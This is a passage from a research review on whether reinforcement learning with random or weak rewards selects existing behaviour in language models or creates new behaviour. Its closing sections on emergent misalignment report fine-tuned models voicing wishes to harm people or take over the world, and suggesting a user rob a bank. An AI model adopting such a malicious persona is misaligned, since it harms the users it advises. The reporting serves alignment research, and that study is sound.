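*Mirage or Method?* disputes that conclusion and argues that random and other weak signals work when a model is already competent at the task, whether or not it has seen the test. The arithmetic problems do not distinguish well between the two explanations, because they are a different kind of task from competition problems as well as being new. A typical answer is 8586.00036544592, and Qwen's accuracy fell with every step added to the calculation. A model that is strong at competition mathematics may be fairly weak at long decimal arithmetic, and if so, we would expect no gain under either explanation.

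Wu and colleagues also find that much of Qwen's apparent improvement on MATH-500 only raises its score to what it already gets without the official chat template. They interpret this as memory recall, but learning to cope with a template would help on unfamiliar problems as well as remembered ones, so recall isn't needed to explain this part of the gain.

### Looking for the memory inside the model

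Memorisation alone would not explain why Qwen did not give the answers before training. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* that training on spurious rewards switches the model from working problems out to retrieving stored solutions, and they look for this change inside the network.

The first evidence comes from perplexity, a measure that is lower the more probable a model finds a text. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, the perplexity of the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while that of the full text, including the question, rose. Both rose in Llama and OLMo. Qwen was getting worse at predicting mathematical text in general but better at producing these answers, as one would expect if it was recalling memorized answers.

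To locate the memory, the team copied internal activity from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this reproduced. The results suggested that layers 18 to 20, in the middle of the network, trigger retrieval. Layers from 21 onwards seemed to adjust to the retrieved signal. Restoring the original weights in part of layers 18 to 20 cut the trained model's accuracy from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 questions that the team classed as leaked, but made no difference on LiveMathBench.

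However, the team classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so any improvement would put a question in that class, including one due to better formatting. Wu and colleagues also found hardly any sign of contamination in Minerva Math, the team's other main example of a contaminated test (see the table above). The untrained model scored 78% on the leaked MATH-500 questions, which is surprisingly high for questions chosen because it had got them wrong, and suggests it was probably already close to solving many of them.

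A later test in the same paper better shows how much of the gain depends on this circuit. The team built a detector that reads layer 19 and responds to prompts that look memorised. When it fired, they halved the activity of 50 neurons in that layer. Among 128 MATH-500 questions that the model answered correctly only after training, the detector fired on 79, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong. The detector never fired on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. So the circuit seems to be real and specific to familiar problems, but 109 of the 128 improvements remained. Some of those may depend on memory stored elsewhere, since Yan and colleagues believe retrieval is partly spread across the network.

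They also report a small gain on LiveMathBench, which came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They tentatively attribute it to better formatting or to abilities the model already had. Contamination probably accounts for part of the gain on MATH-500, but it cannot account for all of it if smaller gains also appear on problems the model has not seen.

### Starting models that respond differently

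Mao and colleagues shift attention from a model's present score to what they call its reachability: how far, and how readily, the model can improve under a stated kind and amount of training. Formally, they fix a set of permitted training procedures and a budget *B*, and define the reachability of a starting model as the highest expected score that any of those procedures can give it:

$$\mathrm{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0))\big]$$

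Here *θ₀* is the starting model, 𝒜 is a training procedure, and *J* is the score afterwards. If the permitted procedures may not use correct answers, the model can improve by at least the average gain from random rewards.

The experiments testing this used OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers have published checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout its training. The test questions were newly generated arithmetic word problems, such as working out someone's change after a purchase. The runs were small, with 500 updates and responses of at most 96 tokens.

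One experiment tests the model-strength account. If strong models benefit because fewer of the responses that a coin toss rewards are wrong, then two models trained on the same responses and coin tosses should do equally well. Mao and colleagues took one checkpoint from the end of pretraining, which scored 2.5%, and another from 5 billion tokens later, in mid-training, which scored 13.5%. Each checkpoint wrote a set of responses, and both checkpoints trained on each set 16 times. The medians below are calculated from the published results of each run.

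| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Start | Mean end | Median end | Best end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 3.1% | 2.8% | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 18.0% | 11.5% | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 5.4% | 4.5% | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 27.2% | 19.0% | 57.0% |

When both checkpoints trained on responses that the mid-training checkpoint had written, the mid-training checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the pretraining checkpoint gained 2.9. The responses and rewards were identical, so the difference must come from the checkpoints themselves. Clipping cannot explain the difference because the experiment didn't use it.

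The result is less reliable than the averages suggest. The most striking figure, a rise from 13.5% to 80.0%, comes from a single run, and the median run in the same group ended below its starting score. Mao and colleagues planned six statistical tests in advance, and only one remained significant after correction for the number of tests. It showed that the mid-training checkpoint's score *changes* more when it trains on the other checkpoint's responses, but not that it improves more often.

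The starting scores also depend on which part of each answer is scored. The pretraining checkpoint often solved a problem and then made up another, and the scoring program could take its number from the wrong problem. When the team counted only the text before the invented question, the pretraining checkpoint started at 41.5% and the mid-training checkpoint at 14.5%. Training then lowered the pretraining checkpoint's score and raised the mid-training checkpoint's, to 38.4% on one set of responses and 39.3% on the other. On average, training only brought the mid-training checkpoint close to the pretraining checkpoint's starting score. The two checkpoints do respond differently to the same training, but part of the change was in how they presented their answers.

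### Gibberish problems and the task instruction

According to the spread formula, prompts influence a random walk too. To see how much, Mao and colleagues used random rewards to train the last mid-training checkpoint, which scored 20.5%, on prompts in which random tokens replaced the mathematics problem. Some prompts kept an instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. Others contained only random tokens.

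The best of 32 runs with the instruction reached 68.5%, while no run without it scored above 23% at any check. A model can apparently improve at arithmetic with random rewards and no arithmetic problems, as long as the prompt still specifies the type of task.

But large gains were rare even with the instruction. Four of the 32 runs that kept it gained more than ten points, eight collapsed to 5% or lower, and the average run ended at 17.5%, lower than it began. No run without the instruction gained more than ten points, but the difference between four and none is not statistically reliable. Half of the runs with the instruction changed by more than ten points in one direction or the other, compared with none of those without it, and that difference is reliable. The two kinds of prompt also used differently chosen random tokens, so the instruction may not be the only cause of the larger changes.

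Real arithmetic problems did no better than gibberish. Of the 32 runs that trained on them, three gained more than ten points and 15 collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B did somewhat better with the instruction and gibberish, rising from about 44% to 51% on average over eight runs, but Llama-3.1-8B fell from 25.5% to 16.6%.

These results fit an experiment by Clay and colleagues (2026) that Mao and colleagues describe. Qwen2.5-Math improved when it trained on mathematics prompts with random rewards. When the prompts came from everyday chatbot conversations instead, it hardly improved on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another. Random rewards seem to act on whatever behaviour the prompts bring out.

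### When a model becomes able to improve

Mao and colleagues also trained OLMo-2 from each of 37 checkpoints, using true rewards in some runs and random rewards in others. Early in pretraining, neither helped. By the end of pretraining, true rewards raised the score by 79.5 points on average and random rewards by 4.3. Soon after mid-training began, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, because four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5% while the other four ended below 18%.

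This response remained unstable during mid-training. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change under random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and exceeded ten points at only three. Of the 96 random-reward runs that began from these checkpoints, 15 ended at 50% or higher, compared with none of the 200 that began from pretraining checkpoints. When the team required answers in the format the prompt requested, all 15 fell below 50%, and 11 scored zero.

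OLMo-2's mid-training data included grade-school arithmetic problems, which may explain the timing of the change. The test problems were new, so the model could not have memorized their answers, but it had been trained on the same skill. This supports the view in *Mirage or Method?* that familiarity with a kind of task can be enough for rewards without information to change a model, though for OLMo-2 it was enough only some of the time.

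The clearest evidence that models with the same score can differ in how much training improves them comes from runs with true rewards. Two pretraining checkpoints, taken after 462 billion and 839 billion tokens, both scored 3.5%. In their best runs with true rewards, the earlier one reached 8.5% and the later one 55.0%. The gap remains when all the runs are compared. The averages over four runs were 5.3% and 31.1%, and the later checkpoint's worst run, at 16.5%, beat the earlier one's best. With random rewards, neither checkpoint got above 4.5%.

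When rewards are random, picking the best run means scoring every run against the correct answers, which brings back the information that the random rewards were supposed to exclude. Mao and colleagues calculate that choosing one run out of eight can convey up to three bits. Even one bit is enough to choose between a run that reached 80% and one that collapsed. The team also chose its training settings after 1,224 exploratory runs. An average over all the runs avoids the first of these problems, so it is a fairer measure of what random rewards do.

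### What the explanations leave open

Under each of the rival explanations, the reward did not supply the content of the improvement. Mao and colleagues prove this for random rewards by showing that if a training run is repeated with the same random draws but a different answer-checking program, the model writes the same responses and receives the same updates throughout. This supports the first half of the premise, that the reward could not have specified the new behaviour.

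The second half, that the behaviour came from the pretrained model, does not follow as directly, because the model could also learn from its prompts and its own responses during training. Mao and colleagues say that their proof does not show that the complete ability existed beforehand. The proof also covers only rewards that do not depend on the response. Format rewards depend on how a response looks, and the single problem in Wang and colleagues' experiments had a nearly correct label. Both kinds of reward carry some information, so the premise has to rest on the amount being small.

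It is also unclear why random rewards helped consistently in one set of experiments and erratically in others. Shao and colleagues saw large gains with every reward probability they tried except zero, whereas many of the OLMo-2 runs ended lower than they began. Oertell and colleagues, whose objection Chen and colleagues summarise, found no consistent improvement and attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation. But they used a learning rate one-fifth as large, half the batch size and much shorter responses. A steady bias from clipping would help explain consistent gains, and it may matter more in some set-ups than in others. The teams used different models, prompts and problems, so we cannot tell from their results how much each cause contributes.

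These experiments also do not show what changes in a model when it becomes able to improve this way. Mao and colleagues suggest that it may begin to combine knowledge and skills it had acquired separately, or that the change may be more superficial, such as a way of writing answers that produces correct ones more reliably. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing what the untrained model could already produce given many attempts at each problem.

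## Selecting existing behaviour versus creating new behaviour

The argument's second premise requires that the improved behaviour was already in the base model. Whether it was depends on how many attempts we allow the model. A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any correct solution, and by that standard training never creates anything. The distinction between selecting and creating behaviour is therefore useful only if we limit the number of attempts. Training then *selects* a behaviour if the earlier model would have produced it within that limit, and *creates* it otherwise.

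### Where the line falls

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

The average of this chance over a set of problems is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

A model that succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6% chance of solving the problem at least once in 16 attempts, a 23% chance in 256, and a nearly 100% chance in 10,000. Suppose reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 50%. This would probably look like new behaviour to someone who had tested the earlier model 16 times, but like selection of existing behaviour to someone who had tested it 10,000 times. Even after 256 failures in a row, a true success rate of about 1.2% is still consistent with the data at the usual 95% level.

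A training run can only reinforce responses that the model samples, so the number of samples limits which behaviours it can reward. The one-problem run sampled 1,024 responses per step, so a response with a one-in-a-thousand chance would appear about once per step, while one with a one-in-a-billion chance would probably never appear. Any response that training rewards directly is therefore one the model could already produce at that step. Training can still produce new behaviour in stages, if making one behaviour common makes a rarer variation of it likely enough to be sampled.

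### Multiplying the odds

An idealised formula shows how much a reward has to change. Suppose that training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, with strength *β*, for moving away from the earlier model. If the penalty is the standard one (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and the model can adopt any probabilities at all, the best solution for a single prompt is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

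Here *π*(*y*) is the probability of response *y*, *r*(*y*) is its reward, and *Z* is a constant that makes the new probabilities add to one. With rewards of 0 and 1, every correct response gets the same multiplier, so the odds of a correct response (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are multiplied by *e*^(1/*β*).

Qwen's use of Python rose from roughly 65% to 90% of responses under most of the rewards that Shao and colleagues tried. A rise from 65% to 90% multiplies the odds by about 4.8, from 1.86 to 9. A rise from 0.1% to 50% multiplies them by 999, from 1/999 to 1. The same formula describes both changes. Because the reward enters it as an exponent, the second change needs a reward about 4.4 times as large relative to *β*.

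Under this formula, a response with zero probability would stay at zero, and two equally rewarded responses keep their relative frequency. Every update, including the one by a factor of 999, therefore looks like selection, because the formula treats any change as a reweighting of existing responses. So we can't use the formula to determine whether reinforcement learning only selects.

It also describes where training would end if it ran to completion, not how long that would take. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, with one rewarded and one unrewarded option, the log-odds of choosing the rewarded option rise at a rate proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of choosing it. The rise is about 228 times slower when *p* is 0.1% than when it is 65%. A short run will therefore mostly amplify common behaviours, even if a much longer one would have amplified rare ones.

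Whole responses may also be the wrong unit for telling selection from creation, because selecting among steps a model already takes can amount to creating a new solution. Suppose a solution requires 20 choices and the model makes each one correctly half the time. It completes the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the accuracy of each choice to 95%, multiplying the odds of a correct choice by 19, the model completes the solution 36% of the time. Each correct choice was common in the earlier model, but a few hundred samples from it would almost certainly not have included the whole solution.

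### How much a reward can specify

The second premise infers where the behaviour came from by counting information. If a fraction *p* of responses earn a reward of 1, each reward carries

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is one bit when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.08 bits when it succeeds 99% of the time. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, use the same measure to compare reinforcement learning with imitation. For *k* responses to a prompt, they count *k* times *H* bits of useful information, and treat the text of the responses as noise until the rewards mark which ones were good. The measure is an upper limit, since a coin toss also carries one bit, though not about correctness.

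The main objection to this argument is that training on few prompts can still supply a lot of feedback, which makes the description "one example" misleading. Wang and colleagues got their best average for the algebra problem at step 1,540, by which time the model had made about 1.58 million attempts at it. If each attempt in the first 100 steps supplied one bit of feedback and each later attempt supplied 0.08 bits, the total would be about 220,000 bits, or 28 kilobytes, roughly the size of a 4,600-word plain text file.

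Nearly all the information in the rewards for the million attempts is redundant, because anyone with the problem, its label and the checking program could compute every reward without learning anything else. The attempts mainly added computation. The label was the only outside information about the answer, and the base model already gave that answer, 12.8, in 6.3% of its attempts, so telling the model to prefer it takes about four bits. Choosing this problem out of 1,209 could convey about ten more.

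With enough trial and error, though, computation can produce behaviour that was absent at the start, even from a signal with little information, so the premise has a gap. Marks and colleagues point out that networks with random initial parameters have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning, without any games played by people. The rules of these games fit on a few pages and specify almost nothing about good strategy, and there was no pretrained model to supply it.

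A model can learn much less from one algebra problem than from a board game. A network that plays against itself keeps meeting new positions and stronger opponents, whereas the model trained on the sail problem soon mastered it and kept seeing the same question. The information argument is fairly convincing for that run, but less convincing for reinforcement learning on many varied problems, even when every reward is a single bit.

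### Thirteen trained parameters

Morris and colleagues avoid the difficulty of counting feedback by limiting how much training can store. They start from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each one. Even in its smallest form, LoRA trains about three million parameters in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Schulman and colleagues had already shown in 2025 that LoRA can match full fine-tuning at that setting.

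The new method, TinyLoRA, builds each correction from fixed random matrices that act along the main directions of the existing weights. Training only sets how much of each matrix to mix in. Many layers can share the same mixing numbers, so the method can train as few as one parameter.

Reinforcement learning that trained only 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%. With 120 parameters, it reached 95%. Imitation reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because a model trained by imitation has to learn every detail of a demonstration, while a reward separates the relevant details from the irrelevant ones.

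This supports the second premise more strongly than a count of rewards does. The final model differs from the original by 26 bytes, however many responses it wrote during training, and 26 bytes cannot contain a method for solving word problems. Morris and colleagues theorise that the knowledge was already in the model and only its style had to change, perhaps towards longer answers.

The size of the improvement is less certain. In a second set of experiments, which used harder training problems, the same model's GSM8K score before this training was 88.2%, according to another team's evaluation. With 13 trained parameters, it scored 91.8%, a gain of under four points. On MATH-500, the same training raised the score from 64.6% to 74.6%, about three-quarters of the gain from full fine-tuning, which reached 78.2%. These models had also already been post-trained as assistants. Llama models needed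 roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. All the tests were in mathematics, and Morris and colleagues say the results may not hold in other fields.

Related work treats small updates as a sign that the model already had the ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example can elicit much of a model's maximum performance when the ability is latent. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes eliciting an ability from teaching one by whether training has to encode predictive structure that the model lacked. It notes that a latent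 ability and an absent one can look identical before training.

This distinction is different from the one based on sampling. Picking out a response of probability *p* takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a one-in-a-thousand response takes about ten bits, and 26 bytes would be enough to pick out a response with a probability of about 1 in 10⁶². No one would ever sample such a response, so a model that began to give it would have a new behaviour under the sampling definition. A small update can therefore lead to a response that the pretrained model would never have written, even if nearly all of the content comes from the pretrained model. This makes the claim that a behaviour came from the pretrained model easier to defend for the behaviour's components than for the behaviour as a whole.

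### What base models solve with more attempts

The best-known evidence for selection comes from giving the base model more attempts at each problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that base models could already sample the reasoning paths that models produced after RLVR. The range of problems a model could solve often narrowed during training. Six popular algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger one, could add reasoning patterns that the base model didn't have.

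In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained newer models, Qwen3 base models, with GRPO. They tested them on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, drawing 512 responses per problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at least once.

| Model | 1 attempt | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
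| Qwen3-4B, after RL | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 58.1 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, after RL | 28.3 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 66.8 |

Training nearly doubled the smaller model's success rate on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts, the trained model no longer did better than the base model. To see how this can happen, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, so it scores 5% with one attempt and about 99% with 100. If training raises the success rate to 50% on one problem and lowers it to 0.1% on the other, the trained model scores 25% with one attempt but only 55% with 100.

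Lucky guesses probably contribute to the base model's scores at high *k*. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would be right at least once in 256 attempts on about 23% of problems. Real models don't guess at random, and the trained model can also be lucky. But the base model gives more varied answers (9.4 different answers in 16 attempts, compared with 8.0 for the trained model), so it may have guessed the answers to some of the problems it "already solved".

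An equal total also doesn't mean that the two models solve the same problems. If training made some problems solvable and an equal number unsolvable, pass@k would not change. So the table is good evidence that this training did not increase the number of solvable problems, but weaker evidence that it created no new solutions.

### Borrowing the trained model's tokens

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the changes that produce the gain. If reinforcement learning only made the base model more consistent, sharpening the base model's own probabilities should work as well. To do this, they sampled responses in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, so a response twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely.

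On MATH-500, this recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning, depending on the model. On AIME it brought no consistent gain, and it did no better overall than having the base model always write its most probable token. The sampling method may explain part of the failure, since the share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. But sharpening can also be expected to fail on hard problems because it favours the most probable answer, which is often not the correct one that a true reward would favour. For example, if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one wrong answer 60% of the time, raising these probabilities to the fourth power lowers the right answer's share to about 16%.

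In the main experiment, the base model and the trained model each predicted the next token from the same partial response. If both ranked the same token as most probable, the base model sampled the next token from its own probabilities. Otherwise, the trained model's most probable token was used, which happened for only about 4% of tokens. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this method raised the AIME success rate on one attempt from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model alone. It therefore recovered 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, it recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for two Qwen models and a Llama model.

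The first word accounts for 35% of this gain. The trained model usually begins with "Alright", and when Zhang and colleagues made the base model begin with the same word and then continue on its own, its success rate rose to 13.2%. After that opening, using the trained model's choices where the two models disagreed added another 5.2 points. Using the base model's own top choice at those points added only 1.5, so the trained model's particular choices mattered.

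They were also hard to imitate. Trained models often write "Wait" before checking their work, but a rule that forced the base model to write it after certain formulas cut its success rate to 4.5%. In 38 successful responses to problems the base model had failed 16 times, pauses and opening words made up only about 2% of the replacements, while three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording.

These results partly support selection. The base model can write 96% of a successful solution, so it must already have most of the algebra and the language. But the other 4% still amounted to about 240 replacements in each of those 38 responses, and each replacement changed the text that the base model was continuing. As in the 20-choice example, small choices can add up to a solution that the base model would rarely complete alone.

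The combined system solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, about six points more than either model alone. Its lead over the trained model is probably not due to chance, though its lead over the base model could be. Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not establish that reinforcement learning creates solutions the base model could not produce, because the combination is a third system and no finite number of samples can cover everything a model can write. The result does suggest that the trained model makes useful choices that its own pass@256 score does not reflect, since training also made its responses less varied.

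### Problems the earlier model did not solve

Other teams report results that look like new behaviour. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual. On some tasks, they report, the starting model failed on every attempt and the trained model succeeded on every attempt. The number of attempts was finite, so the starting model's true success rate may not have been zero. But even if it had been 1.2%, the most that 256 straight failures would allow, and the trained model succeeded 99% of the time, the odds of success would have risen by a factor of about 8,000, which is a new ability for someone using the model in the ordinary way.

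Liu and colleagues attribute the discoveries to long training and unfamiliar tasks, which may explain part of the disagreement with Yue and colleagues. Base models are trained on a great deal of competition mathematics, so in that domain reinforcement learning has many existing behaviours to select from and fewer new ones to find. Sun, Cao and colleagues, who asked whether reinforcement learning can teach new algorithms, conclude that it can discover something new, "but only when trained wisely". In their experiments, training led to a sudden breakthrough on some problems and failed outright on others.

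Chess makes it easier to know what a model has learned before reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch on human games. They then taught the models by imitation to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move, and finally applied GRPO to puzzles. A model earned the reward only if every move in its solution was right. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly amplified correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it could make correct moves that had been almost absent more likely, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

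Because of that mixture, a pass@k score can stay flat while new solutions to some hard puzzles offset losses on others. In the larger models, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed, and sometimes fell slightly, even as success on a single attempt kept improving. Behaviour that is "almost absent" can still be reachable. A chess position usually offers a few dozen legal moves, so a model that samples often enough will try most of them, though it may never produce the whole solution.

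Pretraining still determined how well this worked. Models with more pretraining started higher and improved faster for the same amount of reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. General-purpose language models have much less chess ability to build on, and *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) describes them as too weak at chess for RLVR to get started. This dependence on pretraining fits both views, because selection needs existing behaviour to select from, and creating a new behaviour by trial and error needs a starting point that earns an occasional reward.

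Marks and colleagues cite another chess study as evidence against the view that post-training only elicits abilities a model already has. Donoway and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small pretrained models on difficult chess puzzles, and the models seemed to acquire the ability from scratch. The result is less clearly evidence against the same view of reinforcement learning, because fine-tuning on solutions would supply far more information than a reward does. In support of the elicitation view, Marks and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data. Marks and colleagues conclude that it is "very poorly understood" how far post-training is just elicitation.

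*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues) reports that models can learn new skills in reinforcement learning by combining skills they already have. For example, a model that can apply each of two functions learns to apply one to the result of the other. The earlier model had both functions but could not reliably combine them, so whether this counts as selection depends on whether the behaviour in question is the individual skills or their combination.

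*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trained a model on logic puzzles, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with no mathematics at either stage. With 32 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 29 of 100 very hard mathematics problems that the original had failed, and failed five that the original had solved. Some turnover is expected by chance, since a model with a 2% success rate per attempt has only a 48% chance of solving a problem in 32 attempts, but chance would not normally produce such a lopsided result. The researchers attribute the gain to better search and checking with knowledge the model already had. Some of the gain may have come from the imitation stage rather than from reinforcement learning.

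### What follows from a gain with random rewards

If a gain from random rewards is real, it is good evidence that selecting existing behaviour can be enough to improve a model's scores. It does not show that training with accurate rewards only selects existing behaviour. The two kinds of training can produce similar scores in different ways, and accurate rewards can first amplify the same habits and then produce behaviour that random rewards could not.

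The information in a reward may often add to the gain, since accurate rewards did better than random ones both on MATH-500 and on Wu and colleagues' newly generated arithmetic. The extra gain could still come from selection, because an accurate reward can favour rare correct responses and a random one can't. We can't tell from the random-reward result, which only concerns the part of the gain that needs no information from the reward.

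The length of training matters for the same reason. Shao and colleagues used short runs, which favour habits that were already common, whereas *ProRL* found its apparently new solutions after much longer training. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, the best share of computation to give reinforcement learning grew with the total budget, rising from 5% to 32% for a 20-million-parameter model. Marks and colleagues likewise expect the case for "just elicitation" to weaken as developers scale up post-training.

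The information argument also does not apply to post-training by imitation. A demonstration several hundred tokens long can carry far more than one bit, and developers can use it to show a behaviour that the base model would almost never produce. Assistants usually get some training of this kind, so even if the second premise is true of every reinforcement learning run in this section, it could still be false for much of the training that shapes an assistant's behaviour.

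## Does the inference carry over from mathematics to character and values?

The argument's third premise is that what holds for mathematical reasoning also holds for character and values. The one-problem and random-reward experiments did not test this. The main support comes from separate research on how language models represent characters and how narrow training changes them, which gives good reason to think that fine-tuning can bring out characters a model learned in pretraining. But nearly all of that research used training that consistently demonstrated or rewarded a trait, which is a very different signal from random rewards or a single algebra problem.

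### The persona selection model

In the persona selection model described by Marks and colleagues, post-training "elicits and refines" the Assistant, one of the many characters a language model learned to simulate in pretraining. The Assistant is distinct from the network that simulates it, as a character is distinct from its author. To predict how an AI product will behave, we should therefore ask what the Assistant is like.

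The word "refines" makes this weaker than pure selection. Marks and colleagues say that the refinements happen "roughly within the space of existing personas", so the Assistant could have a combination of traits that no character in the pretraining text had. They compare post-training to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones to different purposes in different vertebrates. A persona could come from pretraining as a bird's wing comes from an ancestor's forelimb, and still show behavior that the base model would hardly ever have produced.

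They give several reasons to expect a network to reuse its personas. Simulated characters already have goals and can act on them in varied situations, which makes them a convenient starting point for an assistant. Post-training also consists almost entirely of dialogues in which developers reward behavior that would be plausible for a helpful, knowledgeable person. And training, like evolution, probably tends to adapt existing mechanisms.

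The point about plausible conduct applies better to ordinary assistant training than to few-prompt RL. By the end of the one-problem run, the model answered its training problem in near-gibberish. No human-like character writes that way, so the persona selection model does little to explain what that training selected.

### Fine-tuning as conditioning

On the strictest version of the selection view, fine-tuning is conditioning, and each training example changes the probability of each persona by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence:

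$$P(\text{persona} \mid \text{answer}) = \frac{P(\text{persona})\,P(\text{answer} \mid \text{persona})}{\sum_{q} P(q)\,P(\text{answer} \mid q)}$$

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a model treats the Assistant as helpful with probability 90%, sarcastic with 8% and malicious with 2%. A developer then trains it on one harmful answer to a medical question.

| Persona | Before | Chance of giving the bad answer | Product | After |
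|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 90% | 0.01 | 0.009 | 39% |
| Sarcastic | 8% | 0.05 | 0.004 | 17% |
| Malicious | 2% | 0.5 | 0.010 | 43% |

One example raises the probability of "malicious" from 2% to about 43%, and a second like it would raise it to about 95%. The example concerned medicine, but a malicious character also behaves badly on other subjects, so the change shows up in unrelated conversations.

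Now suppose the prompt had asked for a harmful answer, say for a training exercise on spotting bad advice. All three characters would be about equally likely to supply one, so the likelihoods cancel out of the formula and the probabilities stay at about 90%, 8% and 2%.

The proportion of bad answers also affects which persona fits the data best. The sarcastic persona gives bad answers 5% of the time, and the malicious one gives them half the time. In a large data set, the sarcastic persona therefore fits best if one answer in ten is bad, but the malicious persona fits best if one in four is.

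This picture also implies that random rewards give no reason to favour one persona over another, which goes against the third premise. Before training, 2.3% of this model's answers to the medical question are bad (the sum of the products in the table). If a coin toss decides which answers to reward, the rewarded answers are a fair sample of what the model already does, so on average 2.3% of them will be bad too.

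Rewarding correct answers in mathematics would have only a slightly larger effect. If the helpful character solves a problem 60% of the time and the other two each solve it 50% of the time, one correct answer raises the helpful character's share from 90% to 91.5%.

Real training does not follow the formula exactly. One gradient step on one example changes a large model far less than the table suggests, and Marks and colleagues themselves think that the strict view goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The strict view is more useful for predicting the direction of a change than its size.

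### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence that narrow training can change character is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with a reply containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world.

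Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and looked for it in other subjects. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and had GPT-4o write both correct and incorrect answers. They tested the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts, such as one asking what the model would do as ruler of the world. Training on correct answers did not produce misalignment, but training on incorrect answers did in every field, and produced more of it than training on insecure code. One model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

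The effect can be large in smaller models too. According to the OpenAI team's summary, Turner and colleagues got misaligned answers 40% of the time from a 14-billion-parameter model, while 99% of its answers remained coherent.

Mathematics was one of the eight fields, so training on wrong mathematical answers can evidently affect conduct. But the wrong answers here came from a model instructed to write them, and there were thousands of them on varied questions. In the random-reward experiments, the wrong answers were the model's own attempts to answer correctly. On the conditioning view, a deliberate error is much stronger evidence about the character who makes it than a failed attempt at a hard problem is.

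Most demonstrations of emergent misalignment use imitation, but Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also produced it with reinforcement learning. They trained the reasoning model o3-mini in four fields and had another model reward inaccurate responses. Misalignment increased as training went on. Because a reward carries far less information than a written demonstration, they conclude that broad misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Some of the trained models referred to themselves in their written reasoning as a different character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

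This is the closest parallel to the mathematics results, because a low-information signal brought out a broad trait. But the grader consistently rewarded that trait, over many different prompts. In the invented example, 43% of all bad answers come from the malicious character, so a grader that rewards bad answers repeatedly reinforces that character, while rewards assigned by coin toss would not.

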